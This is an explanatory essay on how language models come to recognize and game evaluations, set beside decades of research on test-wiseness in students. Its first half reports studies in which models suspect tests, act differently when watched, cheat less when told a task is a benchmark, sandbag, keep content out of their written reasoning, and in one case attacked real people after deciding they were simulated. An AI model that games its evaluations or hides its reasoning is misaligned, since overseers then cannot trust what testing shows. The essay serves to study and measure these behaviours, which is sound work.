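# Where language models learn to recognize and exploit tests, compared with test-wiseness in people

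## What it means to be good at taking tests, for people and for models

Test-wiseness is the ability to score higher by using features of a test or the testing situation, rather than knowledge of the subject. Psychologists have studied it in students since the 1950s. Developers, governments and outside researchers also test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use questions and staged tasks to find out what the models can do and whether they are safe to release. A model can do well on such a test for reasons that have little to do with what the tester wanted to know, and it is an open question which part of its training makes this possible.

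Take an exam question about a process that does not exist:

> The Torvick process hardens resin in an
> (a) furnace (b) autoclave (c) kiln (d) centrifuge

A reader who knows nothing about resin can still pick (b), because "autoclave" is the only option that fits after "an". Here "an" is a cue, a feature of an item or prompt that gives away either the answer or the fact that it is part of a test.

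Suppose that a model is sorting a company's email. One message says that the company will replace the model that evening. The next contains, for no clear reason, the password to the server that holds its replacement. This coincidence would be unlikely in a real office, so the model may write in its reasoning that the scene is probably a test of whether it will sabotage its replacement. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

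### Three skills that come apart

Picking (b) takes skill at using cues within a test item. Recognizing that the office is staged takes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell an evaluation from ordinary use. If the model then leaves the password alone only because it suspects a test, it is also engaged in evaluation gaming, which means behaving differently because the situation looks like a test.

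Students in an exam hall know they are taking an exam, so psychologists' work on test-wiseness rarely deals with recognizing tests. It is mostly about cues and how to use the time. A model, however, receives both tests and real work as text, and has to infer from that text which one it has been given.

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents behave in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation produced no significant change in its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and the correct objective and an incorrect one moved them in opposite directions. A model's belief about what the tester wants may therefore affect its behavior more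 than the belief that it is being tested.

Gaming a test doesn't always make a model look better. Li and colleagues list several forms of gaming. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters in stages, and at each stage they show the model different material and reward different things.

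Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers train the model on trillions of tokens of unlabeled web pages, books and code, adjusting its parameters at each position to give the token that came next a higher probability. The web contains a great many exam papers, and both knowledge of the subject and familiarity with how exam writers tend to phrase things help in predicting the next line of one.

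Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining that keeps the same objective but switches to a smaller, selected mix of text, often heavy in mathematics, code and questions with worked solutions. The result is a base model, which can be relied on only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions in the same style.

All training after this point is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to behave as an assistant. Developers give it prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and train it to reproduce the answers.

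Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference and compute a margin:

margin = [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The training loss is −log σ(β × margin), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the model learns to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than it did when DPO began.

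Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use example answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one (for example, whether a number matches the correct answer or code passes its tests), and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever the successful attempts contained. Developers use this stage to train models to reason at length in writing before they answer. RLVR reinforces any method that earns the reward, including methods the developers did not intend.

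Some developers skip DPO, some train on human ratings instead, and some go back and forth between stages, but this order is common enough to serve as a timeline. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. If a behaviour is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, it appeared between them. For most leading models, only the developer has the checkpoints, so only the developer can make this comparison. Anyone can make it for a fully open model such as Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes both its checkpoints and its training data. They can also search the data for what the model was trained on between two checkpoints.

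Knowing when an ability first appears does not establish what caused it, though. A base model asked whether a conversation is a test may fail to reply because it has not yet learned to answer questions. After SFT, the same model may reply correctly, and SFT will seem to have taught it to recognize tests even though it learned this from pretraining text. How much this matters depends on how the ability is measured.

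### Four ways to measure evaluation awareness

The most direct way to test whether a model recognizes evaluations is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. Li and colleagues ask each model up to five such questions, each with two possible answers, and score the transcript by the share of "evaluation" answers. They summarize the scores as an AUROC, the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real-use transcript.

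For example, suppose three transcripts from tests score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and three from real use score 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Matching every test transcript with every real one gives nine pairs. The two test transcripts at 0.8 score higher than all three real ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The test transcript therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half.) Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

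Li and colleagues chose AUROC over a count of correct verdicts because a question that mentions evaluations may push the model toward seeing one. Suppose the wording adds 0.2 to all six scores. With a cut-off at 0.5, the number of correct verdicts rises from four to five, though the model is no better at telling tests from real conversations. The ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. Li and colleagues concede that this protection is partial, because the wording might raise the scores of ambiguous real conversations more than those of obvious tests, and so change the ranking.

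The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. The results depend heavily on the question, too. On the same transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive for the exchange (scores of 0.05 or less), but mostly did when asked about the exchange's origin (above 0.89). This difference isn't obviously a mistake, since a benchmark built from real programming tasks appears to have a practical purpose but has an artificial origin. A model that can sort transcripts when asked may never mention evaluation unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what it would notice by itself.

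Researchers can look for verbalized evaluation awareness, which is when a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Usually a second model reads the reasoning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six models with public parameters 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and sampled three responses to each prompt. GPT-5.4 graded every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0.

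A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one. Li and colleagues note that models without a reasoning mode mention evaluations less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of them. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of UK government tests in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that recent models can also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Written reasoning can also be wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation.

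As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a direction in those activations that researchers use to detect one property of the input. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair framed as coming from a real user ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as coming from an AI evaluator. They subtracted the evaluator prompt's activations from the real-user prompt's, averaged the 16 differences to get a direction, and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. In each of the six models, the probe at the best layer separated MASK prompts from ordinary user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

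A probe doesn't rely on the model's answers, so it works even on a base model that cannot yet hold a conversation. But the best layer gives a favorable picture of its performance, since the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several other layers. Benchmark prompts also differ from chats in tone, length and tidiness, and a probe may be picking up any of these. Heidari and colleagues have some evidence that their direction is related to evaluation. When they pushed the activations of four of the models toward its evaluation side, the models generally talked more about being tested. Without the push, though, the probe was nearly useless for predicting which responses would do this. The correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers. Anyone who says that a model "knows" it is being tested should therefore specify the measure.

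Anthropic goes further by having an investigator with tools for reading activations review whole transcripts, which a judge model then scores. With this method, Claude Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts and Opus 5.5 in 36% (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). A transcript counts only if it shows the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. The figures therefore measure recognition and gaming together, and they exclude cases in which the model recognized the test but did not change its behavior.

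**Comparing matched prompts.** The last method looks only at the model's behaviour. Researchers run the same task twice, changing only how much it looks like a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line at the top saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and picked this line because it had looked the most telling in earlier work.

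A difference in behaviour between matched prompts is the best evidence of gaming, but the lack of one is hard to interpret. Fable 5.1 may have failed to recognize from the line that it was being tested, recognized the test without changing its behaviour, or identified both versions as possible tests. The line's phrase "measures agent behaviour" may also hint at how to behave, in addition to announcing a test.

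### How well current models tell tests from use

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large measurement of how well models recognize tests. Nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from an evaluation. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, below a human baseline of 0.92. On agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools, the highest score was 0.95.

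In September 2026, Li and colleagues followed that work with EvalDetectBench, which keeps the basic method but fixes two problems. Needham and colleagues had used one fixed set of five questions, chosen for its performance on GPT-4.1, which understated the awareness of some other models by up to 0.08. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts also explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Every judge found the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural.

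With questions fitted to each model, the 12 models in the study scored between 0.76 and 0.89:

| Models | AUROC, older to newer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6) | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI (up to GPT-5.4) | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

In each company's model family, the newest model did best. None of them is among the strongest models of December 2026, so the best models can probably do better now than these numbers show.

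In another respect, they may overstate it. Of the 413 test transcripts, 315 are chats and 98 are agentic. Of the 333 transcripts from real use, 188 are chats and 145 are agentic. A detector that labeled every chat a test and every agentic session real would score about 0.60 on this collection using format alone. Some of the gap between 0.5 and 0.89 could therefore come from telling chats from agentic sessions.

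An AUROC near 0.88 also suggests more reliability than a model would have when tests are rare. It roughly corresponds to a detector that catches 80% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of real conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, then among 10,000 conversations the detector catches 8 of the 10 tests and flags about 2,000 real ones. A model with this much skill would therefore be wrong nearly every time it flagged a test in ordinary use.

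The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技. It did so without being asked, so the figure measures habit, whereas EvalDetectBench measures ability. To judge ability, we would also need to know how often the model raises the possibility during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the model would be unable to tell tests from ordinary work, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

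### Where the skill might come from

There are four rival answers, and more than one could be right, since a model may learn to use cues at one stage and to suspect that it is being tested at another.

- Pretraining text already teaches it, because the web is full of exams, answer keys, advice on taking tests and, more and more, discussion of how people test AI.
- Fine-tuning on example answers teaches it, because the examples resemble test items and show the model how to respond to them.
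- Reinforcement learning teaches it, because training that rewards a score also rewards working out how the scoring works.
- The tests give themselves away, through careless wording and implausible staging, so that any competent reader would notice and no special training is needed to explain it.

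## How test-wiseness in people was defined and measured

Psychologists first wrote about test-wiseness as a nuisance. In a 1951 chapter on test reliability, Robert Thorndike set out the reasons why one person scores higher than another. Besides knowledge and luck, he included knowing when to guess and having "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues". *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000) credits him as the first to recognize test-wiseness as a persistent influence on scores, while *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003) traces the idea to Lee Cronbach in 1946.

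Thorndike's third ingredient, a keen eye for cues, earns points on every test, whereas luck averages out over several. It can therefore make scores more consistent (more reliable, in psychologists' terms) while making them a worse guide to what people know (less valid). Thorndike thought that the skill was lasting, and that part of it was general and part specific to certain kinds of test. *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness* (Crehan, Slakter and Koehler, 1974) later supported the first claim by testing 539 pupils twice, two years apart, and finding that test-wiseness was stable.

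Gibb, a doctoral student at Stanford, did the first empirical study of the skill in 1964 and wrote a test for it. He defined test-wiseness as the ability to react profitably to secondary cues, which leaves out Thorndike's point about knowing when to guess. A year later Millman, Bishop and Ebel gave the broader definition that most later researchers quote: the capacity to use the characteristics and format of a test, or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They also claimed that this capacity is "logically independent of the examinee's knowledge of the subject matter", which researchers have argued about ever since.

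### The 1965 outline

Millman, Bishop and Ebel also outlined what a test-wise person does. The first half of the outline applies to any test, regardless of who wrote it or why.

- Time use: start promptly and work as fast as accuracy allows. Plan a schedule. Skip or guess at items that resist a quick answer, mark them so that they are easy to find again, and use any time left at the end to reconsider answers.
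- Error avoidance: read the directions closely enough to know what the task is and how to respond. Read each item with the same care. Ask the examiner about anything unclear, if the rules allow it, and check every answer.
- Guessing: always guess if only right answers count. Guess as well if the penalty for wrong answers is milder than the standard one, which reduces the expected gain from blind guessing to zero. Under the standard penalty or a harsher one, guess whenever eliminating options has improved the odds enough.
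- Deductive reasoning: eliminate options known to be wrong and choose from the rest. If two options imply each other, choose both or neither. If one option would make another false, choose at most one of them. If several of the statements are known to be true, keep to options that include them all. Use information that appears in other items.

The second half depends on knowing something about the tester or the purpose of the test.

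- Intent: interpret questions in light of the test's purpose and the tester's past emphases. Give the answer that the tester intended, at the level of sophistication that the tester expects, and consider whether a specific detail matters.
- Cue use: look for habits that set this tester's right answers apart. The tester may make the right option longer or shorter than the others, qualify it more carefully, or make it more general. True statements may outnumber false ones, or the reverse. The right option may tend to appear in one position on the page, or at one point in a logical order, such as the middle of a series. It may be one of several similar statements or one of two opposites, it may use stock phrases, and it may be the only option that fits the grammar. Apart from these habits, weigh specific details, notice words such as "always" and "never", notice when an option resembles the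 question, and use the subject and difficulty of neighbouring items to interpret this one.

Yang points out that the outline combines ways to avoid losing points with ways to gain them. Time use, error avoidance and attention to intent help keep people from scoring below what their knowledge deserves, while guessing, deduction and cue use can raise their scores above that level.

This makes it hard to say whether test-wiseness damages a test. Thorndike thought that it usually does. Pike (1978), in *Short-Term Instruction, Testwiseness, and the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, viewed it more favorably, as skills and knowledge that let people display their abilities "to their best advantage" (quoted in Nguyen). If an able student misreads the directions, her score is too low. Teaching her to read them makes the score more accurate, but teaching her to choose the longest option makes it less accurate.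 The same distinction applies to models. SFT may raise a base model's score merely by getting it to answer the question, which makes the score more accurate.

### Items that only a cue can solve

If a student correctly answers an ordinary history question, the tester cannot tell whether she knew the answer or used a cue. Gibb avoided this problem by writing a test about invented history. It has 70 multiple-choice items that look like difficult history questions, with ten items for each of seven cues. Nobody can know the answers, so a group that reliably scores above chance must be getting help from something in the items.

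The made-up items below work in the same way. Each contains one of the main cues that later researchers have tested. (The stem is the part of an item that comes before the options.)

| Cue | Item | How a test-wise reader uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Longest option | The Halvern treaty collapsed because (a) its sponsor died (b) a war began (c) the signatories never settled which of them would pay for the shared garrison (d) trade fell | Choose (c). Item writers often add detail to make the right answer safely true. |
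| Grammatical agreement | The astronomer Denna Vail is best known for her (a) discovered a comet (b) catalogue of southern stars (c) built an observatory (d) taught the crown prince | Choose (b), the only option that can follow "her". |
| Absurd options | Farmers in the Teral valley used drennick to (a) keep grain dry (b) teach oxen to read (c) protect vines from frost (d) move the sun | Eliminate (b) and (d), then guess. |
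| Similar options | The drug melvane lowers a patient's (a) pulse (b) heart rate (c) appetite (d) body temperature | Eliminate (a) and (b). They mean the same thing, and only one option can be right. |
| Specific determiners | Members of the Sarnish guild (a) never travelled by sea (b) always married within the guild (c) often learned two crafts (d) refused all payment in coin | Choose (c). A single exception would make any of the others false. |
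| Overlap with the stem | Parliament passed the Pellam River Act to (a) raise an army (b) regulate traffic on the river (c) lower the price of bread (d) reform the courts | Choose (b), which repeats a word from the stem. |

Gibb's seven cues were five of these six (all but similar options), plus options with more precise wording and items whose answer appears in another item. In 1982 Smith added a subtler cue, which he called convergence. Suppose the options are "before breakfast", "on a full stomach", "with meals" and "before going to bed". Three involve food and two involve the time of day, and only "before breakfast" involves both. Test writers build wrong options by varying the right one, so the right one tends to have something in common with each of the others. When Smith showed adults the options of such items without the stems, they picked the right answer more often than chance.

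Ruling out absurd or similar options usually leaves two candidates, which complicates scoring. Rogers and Bateson addressed this in a 1991 Canadian test of test-wiseness, which Yang adapted for 390 Chinese students preparing for TOEFL, an English exam for foreign applicants. Students got a point for choosing either of the two options that were not alike on a similar-options item, or either of the opposites on an item with two opposite options. A student who guessed on every item would therefore average half the points on these items and a quarter on the rest, or 9.5 out of 26.

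The students averaged 13.3. Compared with guessing, they did best on absurd options (3.0 points, against 1.5 expected from guessing) and on overlap with the stem (2.2 against 1.25). Similar options also helped them (4.0 against 3). They did barely better than guessing on opposite options (3.1 against 3) and specific determiners (0.9 against 0.75). The last result may reflect a tendency, found in two earlier studies, for Chinese students to choose options with words like "always" more than avoid them. Yang warns, though, that those studies used translated tests and the translation may have affected the answers.

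Yang's instructions encouraged the students to use test-taking strategies and explained the idea with an example. The scores therefore measure how well the students could use cues when prompted. They don't show how often the students would look for cues in an exam on a subject they had studied, where they would often know the answer without needing cues.

### How reliable the instruments were

Most of these researchers reported internal consistency, which measures how closely people's results on the different items in a test are related. It normally runs from 0, when those results are unrelated, to 1. Yang collects figures for instruments by Gibb, by Slakter and colleagues, by Woodley, and by Rogers and Bateson. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (Harvill, 1985) adds an instrument with medical content.

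| Instrument | Items | People tested | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibb, 1964 | 70 | 101 college students trained to use cues, 92 untrained | 0.90 trained, 0.72 untrained |
| Slakter and colleagues, 1970 | 16 | 1,070 pupils in grades 5 to 11 | 0.44 (median across grades) |
| Woodley, 1973 | 30 | 259 adults at an insurance institute | 0.73 |
| Harvill, 1985 | two forms of 24 | 39 entering medical students | 0.65 for each form, 0.79 combined |
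| Rogers and Bateson, 1991 | 24 | 936 students in grade 12 | 0.37 |
| Yang, 2000 | 26 | 390 TOEFL candidates | 0.37 |

Harvill wrote two parallel forms, each with four items on each of six principles: similar options, umbrella terms (an option general enough to include the others), answers given away by other items, convergence, length, and overlap with the stem. Scores on the two forms correlated at 0.68, so people who did well on one tended to do well on the other. Internal consistency was 0.65 for a single form and 0.79 for the two combined, which matches the standard formula for the reliability of a test doubled in length, 2r/(1 + r), where r is the reliability of the original test.

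His sample had only 39 people, however, so an observed correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.82. Harvill also doubted whether the convergence items were worth keeping.

By the same kind of calculation, Yang's instrument would need around 170 items to reach a consistency of 0.79. Yang attributes the low figures in this literature to short tests and to guessing, since people who eliminate two options still have to guess between the others, which leaves a good deal of luck in their scores. An instrument with a consistency of 0.37 can show that one large group uses cues more than another, but it can't reliably identify individuals as test-wise. Models are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can give the same checkpoint thousands of items.

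### One skill or several?

Diamond and Evans tested 95 sixth-grade pupils in 1972 on their use of five cues: length, overlap with the stem, specific determiners, grammar and similar options. Skill with one cue was at most weakly related to skill with another, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.33. Skill with overlap, specific determiners and grammar rose moderately with intelligence, but skill with length and similar options did not. Diamond and Evans concluded that test-wiseness is a set of separate skills specific to each cue, not one general skill.

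Weak correlations would also appear if there were one skill and the scales measured it badly. The expected correlation between two scales is the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scales' reliabilities. In Yang's data, the scale for absurd options had a reliability of 0.10 and the scale for overlap with the stem had a reliability of 0.24. If both measured the same skill, the expected correlation would be √(0.10 × 0.24), or about 0.15. The observed correlation was 0.17. All ten correlations between Yang's five scales were low, from 0.01 to 0.21, but with scales this unreliable they are weak evidence of how many skills there are.

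Factor analysis suits the question better because it can estimate how strongly underlying skills are related after allowing for measurement error. Two teams applied it to Gibb's test. Miller, Fuqua and Fagley, with 181 undergraduates, found two groups of cues. One contained length, precise wording, grammar and overlap with the stem, and the other contained absurd options, specific determiners and answers given away by other items. Harmon, Morse and Morse, with 173 undergraduates, found that one-skill and two-skill models both fitted their data. In the two-skill model, the skills correlated at 0.72. Overlap with the stem and specific determiners fitted neither model, perhaps because the students scored close to chance on them.

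Test-wiseness is most plausibly two or more related skills. Rogers and Yang suggested in 1996 that the cues in the first group work without any knowledge of the subject, while those in the second require some. Researchers studying models should therefore test each cue separately, since a training stage that teaches a model to favour long options may not teach it to notice similar options.

According to Nguyen, Sarnacki's 1979 review found that researchers also disagreed about whether test-wiseness was a product of badly written items or a trait some people have. Sarnacki thought neither view was sufficient and proposed combining them. Cues affect scores only if the test contains them and the person taking it can use them. With models too, flawed tests may explain why there is something to exploit, and training may explain why one model exploits it more than another.

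### What guessing and elimination are worth

On a test of 40 questions with four options each, a student who knows 20 of the answers scores 20 if she leaves the other questions blank. If she guesses blindly on them, she can expect to get a quarter right and score 25. If she can first eliminate two wrong options on each, she can expect to get half right and score 30.

Examiners who want to cancel the effect of guessing often use this correction:

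corrected score = R − W/(k − 1)

Here R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options. The formula treats every wrong answer as a blind guess. With four options, a blind guesser gets on average one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the examiner takes away one point for every three wrong answers.

| Strategy on the 20 unknown items | Right | Wrong | Corrected score |
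|---|---|---|---|
| Leave blank | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Guess blindly | 25 | 15 | 25 − 15/3 = 20 |
| Eliminate two options, then guess | 30 | 10 | 30 − 10/3 = 26.7 |

The correction takes away the blind guesser's whole gain but leaves the other student with 6.7 of her 10 extra points. This is why the 1965 outline recommends guessing after elimination even under a penalty. The correction cancels the gain from blind guessing only on average, so a blind guesser who happens to get 8 of the 20 right ends up with 28 − 12/3 = 24.

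A harsher penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the examiner deducted a full point for each wrong answer, the student who eliminated options would drop to 20, but the blind guesser would drop to 10, well below the score of someone who knew as much and left the items blank.

Rogers and Bateson described a total score as the sum of four parts: answers the person knew, lucky blind guesses, answers found through test-wiseness, and lucky guesses after elimination. In the example, the third student's 30 consists of 20 from the first part and 10 from the last, but the examiner sees only the total.

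### Is elimination test-wiseness or partial knowledge?

Those 10 points are hard to classify. Yang's instructions include a sample item about "slent", an invented substance that supposedly improves steel. The options are that it makes steel transparent, stainless, heavy or rubbery. Most people know that steel is neither transparent nor rubbery, so they can narrow the choice to two by combining a test-taking strategy with a fact about steel.

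Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined test-wiseness as independent of knowledge of the subject, but in the same article they wrote that deduction and most cue use require partial knowledge. Rogers and Yang later offered a way to reconcile the two statements. The skill is independent of subject in that it can be applied to any subject, but a person may need to know a little about the subject to apply it to a particular item.

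Evidence from people supports the idea that test-wiseness and knowledge of the subject work together. After testing 936 students, Rogers and Bateson interviewed the 36 with the highest scores for test-wiseness and the 41 with the lowest, asking them to think aloud as they answered. Students who could not find the answer usually used their knowledge of the subject and test-taking strategies to eliminate an option or two, then guessed. According to Nguyen, the high scorers used only two strategies significantly more often than the low scorers: eliminating options they knew were wrong, and reasoning about options that imply each other. The high scorers' school principals also rated them as more academically talented. When Yang interviewed 40 of the TOEFL candidates, the test-wise ones also knew more.

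Whether elimination should count against a score depends on what the examiner set out to measure. A chemistry student who eliminates two options because she understands some of the chemistry can reasonably score higher than someone who understands none. But a metallurgy student who eliminates rubbery steel has shown only what most adults know. A scoring formula cannot separate these cases because both produce the same marks on the answer sheet.

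Test-takers can't use knowledge of the subject to answer items with invented content, but they still need general knowledge and vocabulary. To use the cue in the item about melvane, a reader must know that a pulse and a heart rate are the same measurement. When Allan tested 51 Cantonese-speaking college students in Hong Kong in 1992, the scale for similar options had an internal consistency of only 0.19. He thought the students might not have known enough English to recognize the synonyms.

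This problem is worse with language models, which know at least something about almost every subject people write exams on. A model that eliminates options successfully may be relying on that knowledge. Length and grammar are clearer evidence of cue use, since they can point to an answer even when the reader knows nothing about the topic.

### Tests with no right answer

Many tests of models measure conduct rather than factual knowledge. The closest human counterpart is the personality questionnaire, in which people answer questions about themselves. To distort the result, a person needs to work out which answers will make a good impression.

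Lawrence Stricker, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, studied test-wiseness in a short memorandum, *Test-Wiseness on Personality Scales* (1967). He began from what he called test lore, the belief that test-wise people score higher on ability tests and distort their results on personality inventories. He suggested that test-wiseness might involve two abilities, answering consistently in an assigned role and judging accurately how desirable a statement sounds.

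Stricker published the full study the same year under almost the same title, *"Test-Wiseness" on Personality Scales* (1967). He measured how accurately people could estimate how often others agree with a statement, judge its social desirability, and pick out the statements that measured the same trait. He also asked people to make a good or a bad impression on standard questionnaires, and measured how far they could move their scores.

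These abilities generally did not correlate with each other. A person who could tell what a questionnaire was looking for was not especially likely to be good at faking it. They were also mostly unrelated to tests of ability, which counts against the idea that clever people are simply better at all of this. With ordinary instructions, the skills had only moderate and scattered correlations with personality scores, so the distortion was less general than test lore would have it. (The objection to Diamond and Evans applies here as well, since unreliable measures would also produce low correlations.)

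The exception was a set of scales that measure the tendency to give socially desirable answers, which correlated consistently with Stricker's test-wiseness measures. People who know which answers are desirable may be more inclined to give them, or people who care about making a good impression may pay more attention to which answers are desirable. Correlations alone cannot separate these explanations. For models, the study is a reason to measure separately whether a model can infer what a tester wants, whether it can act accordingly when told to, and whether it does so without being told.

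Stricker's participants, like students in an exam, knew they were being tested. In the 1965 outline, only the advice on intent involves working out something about the situation, namely what the tester wants.

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, came closer to the problem of recognition with what he called demand characteristics, the features of an experiment from which participants infer what the experimenter hopes to find. He opened by quoting A. H. Pierce, who wrote in 1908 that subjects are cheerfully willing to report whatever the investigator most wants, and that the investigator's questions hint at what that is. Orne (1979), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarized the 1962 article as a case for treating the subject as an active participant whose perception of the whole situation may profoundly affect behaviour.

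Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI's agents responded more to the stated purpose of an evaluation than to being told only that it was one, which fits this account well. However, Orne's participants differ from a model in their motives. He thought that most of them wanted to be "good subjects" and to see the experiment succeed, according to *Demand characteristics in psychological research* in Hypnosis and Suggestion. A model that games a safety test may be trying to pass it rather than to help the tester find out the truth.

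Social psychologists have often responded to demand characteristics by misleading participants about the purpose of a study. The participants still know they are in a study, so even these experiments don't measure how well people can tell a test from ordinary life.

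## How people become test-wise: age, practice and coaching

People might become test-wise by growing up and going to school, by taking a lot of tests, or by having someone teach them. Researchers have studied all three, but their effects are hard to separate because children take more tests as they get older and most coaching courses include practice tests.

Most of this research reports effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. An effect of 0.26 would move someone from the middle of a group to about its 60th percentile.

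### Growing up and going to school

Hampton, Koehler and Slakter (1970), in *Grade Level, Sex, and Selected Aspects of Test-Wiseness*, tested pupils in grades 5 to 11, roughly ages 10 to 17, on four aspects of test-wiseness. Scores on all four rose roughly linearly with grade. Boys and girls did about equally well.

That study compared different children in different grades. Crehan and colleagues followed the same pupils for two years, testing whether they could use four cues: overlap with the stem, absurd options, similar options and specific determiners. Test-wiseness rose significantly in four of their five comparisons. The stability they reported is compatible with this growth if pupils improve together and mostly keep the same rank.

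Neither study shows why older pupils do better. Older pupils know more words and more about the world, which helps them spot an absurd option or two options that mean the same thing, but they have also taken more school tests. The pupils whom Crehan and colleagues followed had also already taken the test-wiseness test once, so some of their gain may have come from practice on it.

Psychologists who study ageing have the same problem. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, warned that researchers who test the same people twice may mistake the effect of earlier testing for maturation. They cited research in which retest gains averaged 0.40 standard deviations or more. Retesting can't fully explain the pupils' rising scores, because scores also rose with grade in the 1970 study, which didn't depend on testing anyone twice. Ordinary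 experience of school tests could still account for much of the rise.

### Taking the test again

The largest single study of practice came about by accident, from an exam that the US Civil Service Commission introduced in 1974 for college graduates applying for federal jobs. The exam had five scored parts and a sixth, unscored part that the Commission used to compare different versions of the exam, so many applicants took two parallel versions of the same part on the same day. Their average score was usually higher on the second.

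To check whether the second version was easier, Wing (1980), in *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items*, used later sittings of the exam, in which applicants took the versions in the opposite order. Across 66,303 people, practice explained the pattern better than differences in difficulty did. The Commission had assigned the extra parts at random, so the gains didn't depend on who chose to take a test twice.

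The gains were largest on induction (such as finding the rule behind a series of letters) and deduction, smaller on arithmetic, and smallest on the verbal part. Practice raised the average on each of the first three by a point or two out of 30. Wing concluded that practice helps most with items built from specific rules and least with items that draw on general information. This agrees with Greene's 1941 suggestion that practice should help where "a generalized rule or method could be learned". Many ways of using cues are rules of this kind, such as eliminating two options that mean the same thing, so practice ought to improve them.

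Some of the gain came from working faster. When Wing ignored unanswered questions, the effect of practice shrank by about a third for induction and by much more for arithmetic. In arithmetic, practice had apparently improved people's pacing more than their skill.

Applicants may have guessed that the extra part did not count and tried less hard on it, which complicates the comparison with the verbal part. They took the unscored version first on four of the abilities, where low effort would have exaggerated the gain, but second on the verbal part, where it would have hidden some of the gain. However, scores on the judgment part, which also drew on general knowledge, rose only slightly even though the unscored version came first. Wing's conclusion about general information therefore doesn't depend on the verbal part alone.

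*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of practice on cognitive ability tests, with 134,436 participants, and found an average effect of 0.26. The effect was larger when people also received coaching and when they retook an identical test. An earlier meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of other studies) by Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns (1984) found an effect of 0.42 for practice on an identical test and 0.23 for practice on a different version. Roughly half of the 0.42 may therefore come from remembering particular questions, and the rest from becoming familiar with the type of test.

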